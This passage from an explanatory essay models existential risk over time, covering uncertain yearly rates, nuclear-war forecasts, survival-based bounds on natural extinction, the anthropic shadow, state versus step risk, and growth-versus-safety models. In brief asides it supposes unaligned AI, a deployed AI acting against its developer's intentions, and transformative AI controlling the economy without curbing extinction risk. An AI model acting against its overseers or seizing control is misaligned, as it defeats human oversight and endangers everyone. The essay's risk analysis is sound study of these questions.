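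A known minimum rate also limits how much uncertainty lowers the risk. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the yearly rate is 0.5% and a 10% chance that it is 5.5%. The average is again 1%, and the uncertainty lowers the risk over a century from 63% to 45%. Over a thousand years, though, the risk is still 99.4%, because even at a yearly rate of 0.5%, survival for that long is unlikely. Ord observes that the Lindy effect fades with time unless the rate might be arbitrarily close to zero.

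Such a minimum can come from a second danger. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* distinguishes mixtures from competing risks. In a mixture, each drive belongs to one of several groups with their own failure patterns, while under competing risks several mechanisms threaten every drive at once. Existential risk can involve both, as in the version of Krueger's example that added a small recurring danger.

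### Forecasts of nuclear war

Forecasts of nuclear war show how much the choice of model matters in practice. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* combined historical evidence, the views of experts and the predictions of forecasters, and arrived at a chance of about 1.1% a year for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between those two countries. (Most nuclear wars would not be existential catastrophes, but the arithmetic is the same.)

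Marginal Revolution's *What is the Probability of a Nuclear War?* (2019) took a similar survey's figure of 1.17% and compounded it over the 75-year life of a child born that year, which gave nearly 60%. Readers objected that the years aren't independent. The blog agreed in an addendum, but said that dependence doesn't make the total smaller and that "it could be larger".

This reply is wrong for the most obvious kind of dependence, in which the years are linked because nobody knows the rate. Jensen's inequality shows that, for a given average rate, this uncertainty can only lower the total risk. A Beta distribution of the same shape as before, with an average of 1.17%, gives a 47% risk over 75 years. The total could be larger if surviving one year somehow made the next more dangerous, but it still couldn't exceed the sum of the 75 yearly risks, which is 88%.

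Three years later, the same blog was more careful. Marginal Revolution's *Cumulative probabilities for nuclear war* (2022) published a chart of cumulative nuclear risk by Max Roser and told readers not to take the figures as highly exact on matters such as independence. It described the chart as a way of showing that people need to think about cumulative risk, which is a reasonable defence of the chart as an illustration but doesn't help anyone who wants to use the figures.

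David Johnston's post "A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip" criticised a graph and an article for turning expert forecasts of around 1% for the coming year into a risk of more than 50% for the coming century. Johnston didn't dispute the experts' yearly figure, but he objected to treating it like the chance of heads on a coin known to be fair. Someone flipping such a coin would still say 50% after a million heads in a row. But a person who puts the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year would surely lower that figure after fifty years of peace, and a calculation that rules this out misrepresents what the person believes.

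Johnston recommended an exchangeable model, in which the order of the years makes no difference but each year's outcome gives evidence about the underlying rate. Ten quiet years followed by a war are as likely as a war followed by ten quiet years, but a forecaster who has seen the quiet years expects more of them. Any mixture of constant-rate models is exchangeable. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that, for infinite sequences of yes-or-no outcomes, every exchangeable model is such a mixture.

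Johnston used an illustrative, deliberately high risk of 5% for the first year. If the risk stays at 5% every year, independently of other years, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for a century is 0.6%. His exchangeable model gives 17%. A Beta(1, 19) distribution for the yearly rate, which also averages 5%, gives 16%. These chances are higher than 0.6% because each year without war lowers the estimated risk. After 40 such years, a forecaster using the Beta distribution would put the next year's risk at 1 in 60, or 1.7%, while one who treats the rate as fixed at 5% would still say 5%.

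With inputs he considered more realistic, the coin-flip model gave a 76% chance of nuclear war within a century and the exchangeable model gave 57%. The correction is substantial, but both figures are alarming. Anyone who used the 76% to argue that nuclear war deserves much more attention could make nearly the same argument with the 57%.

One commenter offered a version with two coins, one that always lands heads and one that is fair. Nobody knows which coin is in use, and the player loses if it lands tails. Each head makes it more likely that the coin is the one that always lands heads, and the chance of ever losing can't be greater than the chance that the coin is fair. Similarly, the probability that a danger ever destroys the world can't be greater than the probability that the world is vulnerable to it.

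*Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) makes a stronger claim, that nuclear catastrophe is inevitable in the long run if nothing is done. Given this limit, the claim is true in a mixture only if a rate of zero has no probability. It is true of the Beta(1, 99) model, although about 1% of the possible worlds still get through 10,000 years. It is false in the fragile-or-sturdy model, where 90% of worlds never suffer a catastrophe. The claim is most plausible if nuclear arsenals carry some minimum yearly risk for as long as they exist. A minimum of 0.1% a year would make the risk over a thousand years at least 63%, whatever else the forecaster was unsure about.

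Johnston called exchangeable models a good first step. A commenter on his post doubted that they would suit very long periods, because the underlying risk changes. An exchangeable model cannot represent such a change, since it assigns the same probability to a war in the first decade as to one in the ninth.

### Starting from the century figure

Another reader asked Johnston how to derive a yearly risk from a long-term forecast. The reader also suspected that many long-term estimates are too high because people may have extrapolated them from shorter-term ones.

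Johnston wasn't sure of a good method, but he suggested starting with a distribution over possible yearly rates, simulating many centuries, and revising the distribution to fit the expert's forecast, which he treated as a noisy measurement of how often a century contains a war. He didn't know how much noise to assume, and the result depends on it. As a rule of thumb, he suggested that a forecaster with no more than about a century of data, or evidence of similar quality, should be wary of simple compounding over a century. With far more data, compounding works well because there is little doubt about the rate.

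People usually make the conversion by assuming a constant rate. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* does this with the tournament forecasts of extinction from engineered pathogens, assuming a rate of zero until the necessary technology exists and a constant rate afterwards. The yearly risk is then 0.00016% on the generalist forecasters' figures and 0.02286% on the specialists', about 140 times higher.

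The correction for uncertainty reverses when we start from a forecast of cumulative risk and work back to a yearly rate. Suppose the cumulative risk over n years is C, and the true yearly rate is fixed but unknown, so that the first-year risk is its average, m. By Jensen's inequality, (1 − m)^n is at most 1 − C, so m is at least 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n). This lower bound is the yearly rate that the constant-rate model would give, so converting the forecast with that model gives the lowest first-year risk consistent with it.

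Ord's estimate of a one-in-six risk over the next century shows how large the difference can be. Under a constant rate, the first-year risk is 0.18%. But suppose there is a one-in-six chance that the world is fragile, with a risk of 10% a year, and otherwise there is no risk. The risk over the century is still one in six, but the first-year risk is 1.7%.

| Model | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
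|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 0.18% | 1.8% | 17% | 84% |
| Beta(1, 500) | 0.20% | 2.0% | 17% | 67% |
| One-in-six chance of a 10% rate, otherwise zero | 1.7% | 11% | 17% | 17% |

For someone deciding how much to spend on safety during the next ten years, the risk over that period is six times as high under the fragile-or-sturdy model (last row) as under the constant-rate model (first row). But over a thousand years, the constant-rate model gives five times the risk. Someone who believed the fragile-or-sturdy model would also lower their yearly estimate quickly, to below 0.18% after 23 years without a catastrophe.

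## What past survival shows about the yearly rate

The constant-rate model suits natural hazards better than any other threat to humanity. Asteroids hit Earth and supervolcanoes erupt about as often now as they did 100,000 years ago, and humans have been exposed to both for a very long time.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked out how high the natural extinction rate could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 200,000 years. This record reflects the risk from all natural hazards, including undiscovered ones that a sum of separate estimates for each hazard might miss.

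### 200,000 years of natural hazards

If the rate is μ a year, a species' chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt), which is almost the same as (1 − μ)^t when μ is small. The chance of lasting 200,000 years is about one in 500 million at a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, and 99.8% at 1 in 100 million a year. Statisticians call each of these figures the likelihood of the rate, meaning the probability of the evidence, here survival for 200,000 years, if that rate is the true one.

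Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took a yearly extinction rate of 1 in 100 million as their baseline and looked for rates that make human survival much less likely. Surviving 200,000 years is ten times less likely when e^(−200,000μ) = 0.1, which gives a yearly rate μ of 2.3/200,000, or 1 in 87,000. It is a million times less likely when μ is 13.8/200,000, or about 1 in 14,000. If humanity's origin is dated earlier, these upper limits on the rate are lower.

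| Track record | Survival ten times less likely | Survival a million times less likely |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (modern humans, from Ethiopian fossils) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (modern humans, from a Moroccan fossil) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. They don't give the probability that the rate is below the limit, because that also depends on what the forecaster believed before considering past survival. A forecaster who was nearly certain that the rate was high could still believe so afterwards.

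Assuming a constant rate introduces little error here, because if the rate varied in the past, the same limits apply to its average. Compounding the yearly rate also introduces little error, because even 1 in 14,000 a year comes to only 0.7% over a century.

Other evidence fits these limits. One of the higher estimates of the extinction rate for fossil mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance a year for each species. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids at least 5 km across hit Earth about once in 6 million years, and the fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years.

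### Baum's objection

Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, agrees that most natural hazards have stayed roughly constant over human history. But he argues that the danger they pose also depends on how people live, which has changed greatly.

The solar storm of 1859 disrupted telegraphs. Estimates of how often such storms occur range from once a century to once every 500 years. For most of human history they would have harmed almost nobody, but one today could damage power grids and satellites. Baum also counts seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an object from space hit the atmosphere or the ground and prompted some military reaction. He suggests that a government could mistake a future one for a nuclear attack. A disease that once wiped out a single isolated group, leaving no trace for archaeologists, could now spread by air travel.

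He adds that the 200,000-year record concerns extinction, not the collapse of civilisation. Civilisation has existed for only about 10,000 years, and for a record of that length, the calculation that gave 1 in 87,000 gives 1 in 4,300. For the 200 years of industrial society, it gives 1 in 87.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that their limits cover only risks that have stayed constant or fallen. For risks that may have risen, they suggest using the limits to work out how much modern life would have to add. If natural diseases now carried a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of extinction, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 on the strictest limit in the table, and would account for nearly all of today's risk.

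The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Baum accepts that hazards nobody could survive must be rare and doesn't claim to know how large the other natural risks are. The limits from past survival are good evidence about hazards that would kill everyone regardless of how they lived, but for a hazard that works through power grids or air travel, the relevant record is only a century or two long.

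### 81 years without nuclear war

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for 81 full years, since August 1945. The test that gave an upper limit of 1 in 87,000 a year for natural extinction gives an upper limit of 2.8% a year for nuclear war. At a constant 2.8% a year, nuclear war would be 94% likely within a century, so the record alone is compatible with anything from almost no risk to near-certainty over that period.

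To get a single estimate, a forecaster needs a prior, a view about the rate before seeing the record. Laplace's rule, the urn formula from the previous section, uses a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that the rule follows from this prior if the trials are independent and share the same unknown probability.

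After 81 quiet years, the rule gives a 1 in 83 chance of nuclear war in the next year, or 1.2%. For longer periods, Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, multiply the yearly chances of no event and update after each quiet year. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for another century is then:

82/83 × 83/84 × … × 181/182 = 82/182 = 45%

The cumulative risk is therefore 55%. Someone who froze the 1.2% and compounded it would get 70%.

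The count leaves out the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Rethink Priorities included them in a simple historical rate of one war with nuclear use in 74 years, or about 1.4% a year, but cautioned against trusting it, mainly because the United States faced no nuclear-armed enemy in 1945. Sevilla and Erdil give a statistical reason for leaving out the first event. If the forecaster chose to start the record at that event, the record was bound to contain it, so its presence is not evidence about the rate.

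The result depends heavily on the prior. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that someone who started the count in 1950, once a second country had the bomb, would have had to put the risk for that year at 50%. It recommends choosing a more reasonable first-year figure, perhaps based on how often all-out wars have begun between the two most powerful countries. If that figure is 1 in M, a Beta distribution like the one in the previous section gives an estimate of 1/(N + M) after N quiet years.

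| Estimate for the first year | Next year, after 81 quiet years | Next century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.2% | 55% |
| 1 in 50 | 0.76% | 43% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.55% | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.09% | 8% |

All four forecasters have seen the same 81 years of survival. Those who started with a yearly risk of 1 in 2 and 1 in 10 now have almost the same estimate, but the one who started at 1 in 1,000 has barely changed theirs.

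The choice of time unit matters less. Counting in months, with a uniform prior on the monthly rate, still gives a century risk of 55%. But the unit can matter a good deal when the record is short. Sevilla and Erdil imagine a region with no earthquakes in the past decade. Treating the decade as one trial gives a 67% chance of another quiet decade, while treating it as ten yearly trials gives 52%. Under their alternative rule, the chance of t more quiet years after T quiet years is 1/(1 + t/T), which is the same in any unit.

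### Crisis years

Laplace's rule treats 1962 and 1995 as equivalent trials. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 between one in three and even. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collects forecasts from the autumn of 2022, another tense period, after Russia had invaded Ukraine. In October, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 16% chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within 12 months. In November, the forecasting company Good Judgment gave 5%.

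A forecast for the century can be accurate even if the risk varies from year to year. Suppose that one year in 30, at random, brings a crisis with a 30% chance of nuclear war, and that the chance in any other year is 0.2%. Compounding the average of 1.2% a year still gives the right risk for the century, as it did for the world whose condition is reset every year. But 1.2% is a bad forecast for any particular year, because the risk that year is either 0.2% or 30%, and a government usually has some idea which it is.

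Crises also change what we can learn from the record. Suppose the 81 years contained three such crises. If each carried a 30% risk, the chance of getting through all three was 34%, so survival was hardly surprising. In this example more than four-fifths of the danger comes from crises, but 78 of the 81 years had none, so surviving those years is evidence only about the risk outside crises. Laplace's rule applied to the three crises alone would give a 1 in 5 chance that the next one ends in nuclear war.

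A long peace doesn't show that the risk has fallen, either. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulates wars since 1823 at a constant rate and compares the results with the relative peace after the Second World War. Most of the simulated histories contain a peaceful period at least as long and as quiet. The study covers wars in general. Nuclear deterrence may have changed the odds, but a few decades of peace isn't enough to prove it.

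### Near-misses

There have been no nuclear wars to count since 1945, so researchers have studied events that might have led to one. In 1960, for example, American early-warning systems mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack and reported it with 99.9% certainty. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) argues that, given such incidents, the yearly probability of nuclear war cannot be zero. It suggests that a global nuclear war might already have happened without Vasili Arkhipov, who opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from a Soviet submarine in 1962, and Stanislav Petrov, who judged a Soviet missile warning to be false in 1983.

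Counting near-misses changes the estimate little, though. Rethink Priorities cites a 2018 list of 18 close calls caused by accidents, or about one every four years since 1945. None led to war, so Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 20 chance that the next one will. Multiplying that chance by the yearly rate of close calls gives a risk of 1.2% a year, about the same as before. If historians found 180 close calls instead, incidents would be ten times as frequent, but the chance of each leading to war would fall to 1 in 182, and the yearly risk would be 1.4%.

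The useful information is how close each incident came to disaster. When a bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961, one of its bombs completed three of four arming steps, though an accidental explosion there would not necessarily have started a war. On the other hand, Rethink Priorities notes that in many false alarms, officers found no other sign of an attack and dismissed the warning, which is weak evidence that the checks work.

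Such details are hard to turn into a rate. Rethink Priorities describes a 2013 study by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, who used the frequency of near-misses to estimate the risk of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Their median estimate was 0.9% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold range.

### The anthropic shadow

All these estimates treat survival as evidence of a low rate. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, object that this can be misleading when a disaster would have left nobody to record it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

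1. Only people who exist can examine the historical record.
2. If a past catastrophe had ended humanity or its ancestors, nobody would be here to examine it.
3. So anyone who examines the record will find no such catastrophe, however high the true rate.
4. A record without one is therefore poor evidence of a low rate, and estimates based on history are too low for the deadliest events.

They illustrate the effect with a supervolcanic eruption that has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and leaves humans a 10% chance of survival. Among 2,000 planets like Earth, the eruption does not happen on 1,000. It happens on the other 1,000, and people survive on 100 of them. Observers now live on 1,100 planets, and only 1 in 11 of those has had an eruption. The true chance was 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high.

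The deadlier the event, the larger the gap between its true rate and the rate estimated from history. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence" in probabilities estimated from history. They think other evidence can help. For example, astronomers can count exploding stars in distant galaxies, where an explosion wouldn't kill the people counting.

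Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their limits. They supposed that early humans had to pass some further step, such as developing language or science, before they could study their own past. If the step can happen early by luck, species that pass it despite a high extinction rate will tend to have short histories. Suppose extinction typically comes after 1,000 years and the step takes a million years on average. The few species that pass the step in time will typically do so after about 1,000 years, so their histories will be much shorter than ours. In the simplest model, with a single step that is equally likely at any time, the correction raises the limits by less than a factor of two.

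The survival record stops being useful evidence about the yearly rate only if the step always takes close to 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this is implausible, partly because the timing of the step seems to have varied widely. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago.

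Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed. He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where Earth's eruptions can't hurt her. Both know Earth's full history. Jill could have found Earth dead, so she can clearly treat its long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack has the same evidence, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason to think that difference is evidence about volcanoes.

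On this view, the fourth step of the argument doesn't follow even if the first three are true. Every living observer finds a record without extinction, but at a high rate there would probably be no living observers after so long. The figure of 5.5 comes from comparing only planets that still have observers, so it doesn't account for how many planets lost theirs.

Suppose Jack finds one eruption in 11 periods, and humanity had a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. He wants to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 11, the rate in his record, or 1 in 2. Among planets where people survive all 11 periods, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as common if the chance is 1 in 2, an effect called the anthropic shadow. But survival through all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11. Together, Jack's survival and his record favour 1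 in 11 by about 72 to 1.

Thomas makes the same criticism of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. In their correction, they take it as given that humans lasted long enough to study their past, and draw conclusions only from the rest of the evidence. When Thomas counts that survival as evidence too, he gets the original, uncorrected limits.

His argument depends on a disputed question, how people should reason from the fact that they exist, and he expects disagreement about it. Still, his case seems stronger, since it is hard to see why Jack and Jill should disagree about volcanoes. The dispute also matters little for nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors who remember them. If one in ten nuclear wars killed everyone, the single-event formula of Ćirković and colleagues would raise the estimated chance of war by a factor of at most 1.11.

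### Dangers with a short record

By the end of 1944, humans had gone 200,000 years without a nuclear war. Applying Laplace's rule to all those years would have put the chance of one in 1945 at about 1 in 200,000. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* recommends starting the count only when the event becomes much more likely than before. For example, a forecast of whether the Gherkin, a London office tower, will collapse should count only the years since it was built.

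The limits on natural extinction therefore don't apply to newer dangers, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show how easily a newer danger could exceed them. If 0.1% of nuclear wars caused extinction, Kennedy's lower estimate of the chance of nuclear war, one in three, would imply a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction in 1962. That is more than four times their most cautious limit for all natural hazards combined.

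When a danger is new, there are no relevant quiet years, so the formula 1/(N + M) returns the forecaster's initial estimate. Quiet years then change that estimate slowly. With a constant yearly risk of 1%, it would take 230 years for survival to become ten times less likely than it would be with no danger. If the danger comes from a technology that improves every year, the early quiet years are even weaker evidence, because the technology was less capable then.

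## When the rate changes: lasting dangers, one-time transitions and the time of perils

Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A state risk accumulates for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, such as exposure to asteroid strikes or the existence of a dangerous technology. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from passing through a change, such as building the first superintelligent AI.

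One technology can bring both a one-time danger and a lasting one. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That danger, if real, would have passed within moments of the test, but the danger of nuclear war has lasted ever since.

### Two curves

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) plots the cumulative risk for state risks and step risks. The curve for a state risk keeps rising, while the one for a step risk jumps at the transition and then stays flat, because the catastrophe has either happened or not. The table compares a state risk of 0.1% a year with a single 9.5% risk in year 15.

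| Danger | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years | 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State risk | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 18% | 39% |
| Step risk | 0% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Both dangers give the same figure for the first century, but only the state risk adds anything in the second.

This matters for any century estimate that consists largely of AI risk. Ord estimates the total risk for the next century at one in six, and the largest part is a risk of about 10% from unaligned AI. If the other dangers are independent of the AI transition, they amount to about 7.4% a century. Repeating the one in six for five centuries gives a cumulative risk of 60%, but if humanity goes through the AI transition only once, in the first century, the cumulative risk is 39%.

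McAleese expects total risk to stop rising almost entirely once a superintelligent AI exists, because a misaligned one would probably already have caused the catastrophe and an aligned one could prevent the other dangers. On that view, the five-century risk would stay close to 17%. But this assumes that only one transition has to succeed, and developers might keep building new and different systems.

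### An AI that keeps changing

A deployed AI that its developer is also upgrading carries both kinds of risk. The longer it is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developer's intentions, and each upgrade produces a system whose behaviour nobody yet knows. Gan therefore includes both hazards in his model.

Suppose the system carries a 0.2% risk for each month in use and a 3% risk at each upgrade. Four upgrades in one year give a total risk of 13.6%. Spreading them over two years raises it to 15.6%, because the system is in use for twice as long with the same number of upgrades. The slower schedule is safer only if the developer uses the extra time to bring the risk of each upgrade below about 2.4%. Pausing upgrades would remove their risk during the pause, but the version in use would still add 0.2% a month.

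Whether a danger counts as a state risk or a step risk also depends on the period of the forecast. An 18-month burst of AI progress is a single step in a forecast of the next thousand years, but for a regulator setting monthly limits it contains many months of state risk and many separate steps.

### Why faster progress can lower risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give each level of technology its own yearly rate. The risk from a level depends on that rate and on how long humanity stays at that level.

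In a hypothetical case, technology takes 50 years to pass through a stage with a 0.1% yearly risk, then another 50 years to pass through one with a 0.3% yearly risk, after which there is no danger. If progress were twice as fast, each stage would last 25 years.

| Cumulative risk after | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 2.5% | 4.9% | 18% |
| Double speed | 2.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |

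After 50 years, the faster world is out of danger, while the slower one still has its worst half-century ahead. Comparing only the risk so far would make faster progress look like a mistake, since it has nearly doubled that risk.

In general, let δ(A) be the yearly rate at technology level A, and v(A) the speed at which technology passes that level. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−H), where

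H = ∫ δ(A) / v(A) dA

Raising the speed at any level lowers H, provided H is finite. If H is infinite, catastrophe is certain, and a temporary increase in speed makes no difference. Stopping forever at a level with any risk also makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs of the past century again, and if this happened enough times, a standoff would presumably end in catastrophe.

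People also care about how long a society lasts, not just its chance of surviving forever. If no safe level exists, progress can make the catastrophe happen sooner. A society that stayed at a yearly risk of 0.01% would last 10,000 years on average, while one that advanced quickly to a permanent 0.1% would last about 1,000.

The result also requires everything that affects the risk to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which protective tools improve on a fixed schedule. The rate at time t is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of dangerous technology. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, H is 2 and the chance of surviving forever is 14%. If A speeds up to (1 + t)^1.5, H is infinite and the chance is zero. Faster progress in AI capabilities would be an acceleration of this kind if alignment research continued at its old pace.

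### Wealth and safety

Nothing so far gives a reason to expect that later technology will be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason is that richer societies will pay more for safety. In their model, a planner decides what fraction x of possible consumption to keep, and gives up the rest to reduce the danger:

yearly rate = c × A^α × x^β

Here c is a constant, α measures how quickly technology raises the danger, and β measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it. In the simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling technology doubles the rate, and halving x cuts the rate to a quarter. If technology doubles and the planner halves x, people consume as much as before and the rate halves. This works because β is greater than α. Otherwise, no society could keep lowering its risk without eventually giving up all its consumption.

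Whether the planner makes the sacrifice depends on a third number, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of their next dollar. When γ is above 1, further consumption can do only a limited amount of good, so a rich society gains more from protecting the life it has than from getting richer. The planner then eventually cuts the yearly rate fast enough to leave a chance of surviving forever. When γ is 1 or less, the planner never cuts the rate fast enough, and catastrophe is certain in the end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite macroeconomic evidence that γ is above 1.

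The yearly rate in this model first rises, while people are poor and willing to take risks for growth, and then falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have proposed one for pollution. The simulation starts in 1949 and puts today's rate at about 0.1%. The rate rises by 2% a year for another 25 years, to about 0.18%, before it falls. The chance of surviving forever from today is about 65%. If technology suddenly leapt ahead by ten years, that chance would rise by 0.7 percentage points.

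These figures are illustrative. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose today's rate to match the 0.1% in the Stern Review, the same modelling assumption that journalists mistook for an estimate. With the simulation's values, the rate eventually falls by only 0.4% a year and so takes about 170 years to halve, which means the dangerous period lasts for centuries even in this optimistic model.

The argument assumes that whoever controls the economy wants to keep humans alive. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a world in which transformative AI is in control and makes no effort to reduce existential risk. In that world, faster growth raises the yearly rate of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result, though they think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting. They also reject the idea that their model counts against regulation,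 because in the model growth makes people safer largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

### When speed itself is dangerous

With step risk, the effect of speed depends on whether new technologies are more dangerous when they arrive together. If each carries a fixed risk however many others arrive that year, going faster brings the risk forward without changing the total. The economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model works like this, with each new technology as one pull of the trigger. But if the yearly step risk grows more than in proportion to speed, perhaps because safety testers can't keep up, going faster raises the total.

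Suppose the yearly step risk grows with the square of the speed of technological progress. Making the same progress twice as fast then halves the total state risk and doubles the total step risk.

| Speed | State risk | Step risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 8% | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Normal | 4% | 1% | 5% |
| Double | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Four times | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Eight times | 0.5% | 8% | 8.5% |

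The safest speed in this example is double the normal one. The revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". A society growing more slowly than that can become both richer and safer by speeding up.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter's commentary on the revision, goes further and claims that slowing down is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions". That doesn't follow, because faster growth increases step risk whenever the rate rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, as a passage from the paper quoted in the newsletter explains. In the table, slowing from eight times the normal speed to twice the normal speed cuts the total by more than half. The mathematics shows that permanent stagnation is fatal if there is any state risk,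 but not whether humanity is currently moving too slowly or too fast.

In the 2024 version, once a society is making sacrifices for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk unless the yearly rate grows faster than speed to the power 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, that power is 5. The threshold is high partly because, in the model, one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works like that, but protective equipment has to be bought for every laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overemphasises the shared kind of protection.

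Delaying AI alone raises a different question from slowing technology in general. McAleese guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point. Ord puts the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 a century, or 0.0001% a year, so if natural risks were the only other dangers, waiting would clearly be worthwhile. McAleese would favour faster AI development only if each year of waiting added more than about one percentage point of existential risk from other sources.

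If that 1% is a yearly rate, it is too low by his own figures. Waiting a year raises the chance of surviving the AI transition from 50% to 51%, so delay improves humanity's odds as long as the yearly risk from other dangers is below 1 in 51, or almost 2%. The limit is that high because AI would have destroyed humanity anyway in about half the cases where another danger did so during the delay. The result depends almost entirely on the guess about how much alignment research lowers AI risk. If a year of research lowered it by only 0.05 percentage points, delay would stop helping at a yearly risk of 0.1% from other dangers.

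### Thorstad's argument

Many people who want to reduce existential risk believe that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value because so many people could live in the future. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second.

If the risk is r in every century, the chance of surviving the next century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving the next two is (1 − r)², and so on. Adding these chances gives the expected number of further centuries:

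(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r

| Risk per century | Expected further centuries |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 6 | 5 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 |
| 1 in a million | 999,999 |

If every century carries Ord's one-in-six risk, humanity can expect only five more centuries. Suppose an effort removes all of this century's risk but leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. Humanity is then certain to survive this century and can expect another (1 − r)/r centuries after it, where r is the risk per century, so the effort gains exactly one century, whatever r is. A century of human life is worth a great deal, but not an astronomical amount. If later centuries are worth more than this one, perhaps because more people will live in them, a higher risk makes the effort less valuable, because humanity can expect to reach fewer of those centuries.

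Thorstad applies similar reasoning to a calculation by Bostrom, who imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for the next billion years. That comes to about 10^16 lives. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^−8, would be worth 100 million lives on average.

Thorstad (2023), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk (Part 1)*, objects that this reduction only sounds tiny. It applies to the cumulative risk over ten million centuries, and an effort that adds 10^−8 to the chance of surviving them must leave that chance at 10^−8 or more. With a constant risk r per century:

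(1 − r)^10,000,000 ≥ 10^−8, so r ≤ (8 × ln 10)/10,000,000 ≈ 1.84 in a million

Thorstad gives a risk of 1.6 in a million per century, which would make the chance of survival about 1 in 9 million instead of 1 in 100 million, but the difference doesn't affect his point. To get from one in six to 1.84 in a million, the risk per century would have to fall about 90,000-fold and stay that low for a billion years. If it stayed at one in six, the chance of surviving that long would have about 790,000 zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

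Dan Keys, who commented on Thorstad's post, found this framing confusing because it assigns every century the same risk, and he preferred to split the future into two periods. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of lasting a billion. To add 10^−8 to the overall chance, people need only raise the 1% to 1.01%. That may still be hard, but it requires no action by people in the distant future.

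Another commenter, Joe Benton, suggested ten dangerous centuries followed by a much safer period. If the risk is one in six in each of the ten and one in a million per century afterwards, humanity has a 16% chance of reaching safety and can expect about 160,000 centuries. Removing this century's risk then gains about 32,000 centuries, compared with one if the risk stayed constant. Benton divided his figure by 20 to allow for doubt about the model, and dividing this gain by 20 still leaves about 1,600 centuries.

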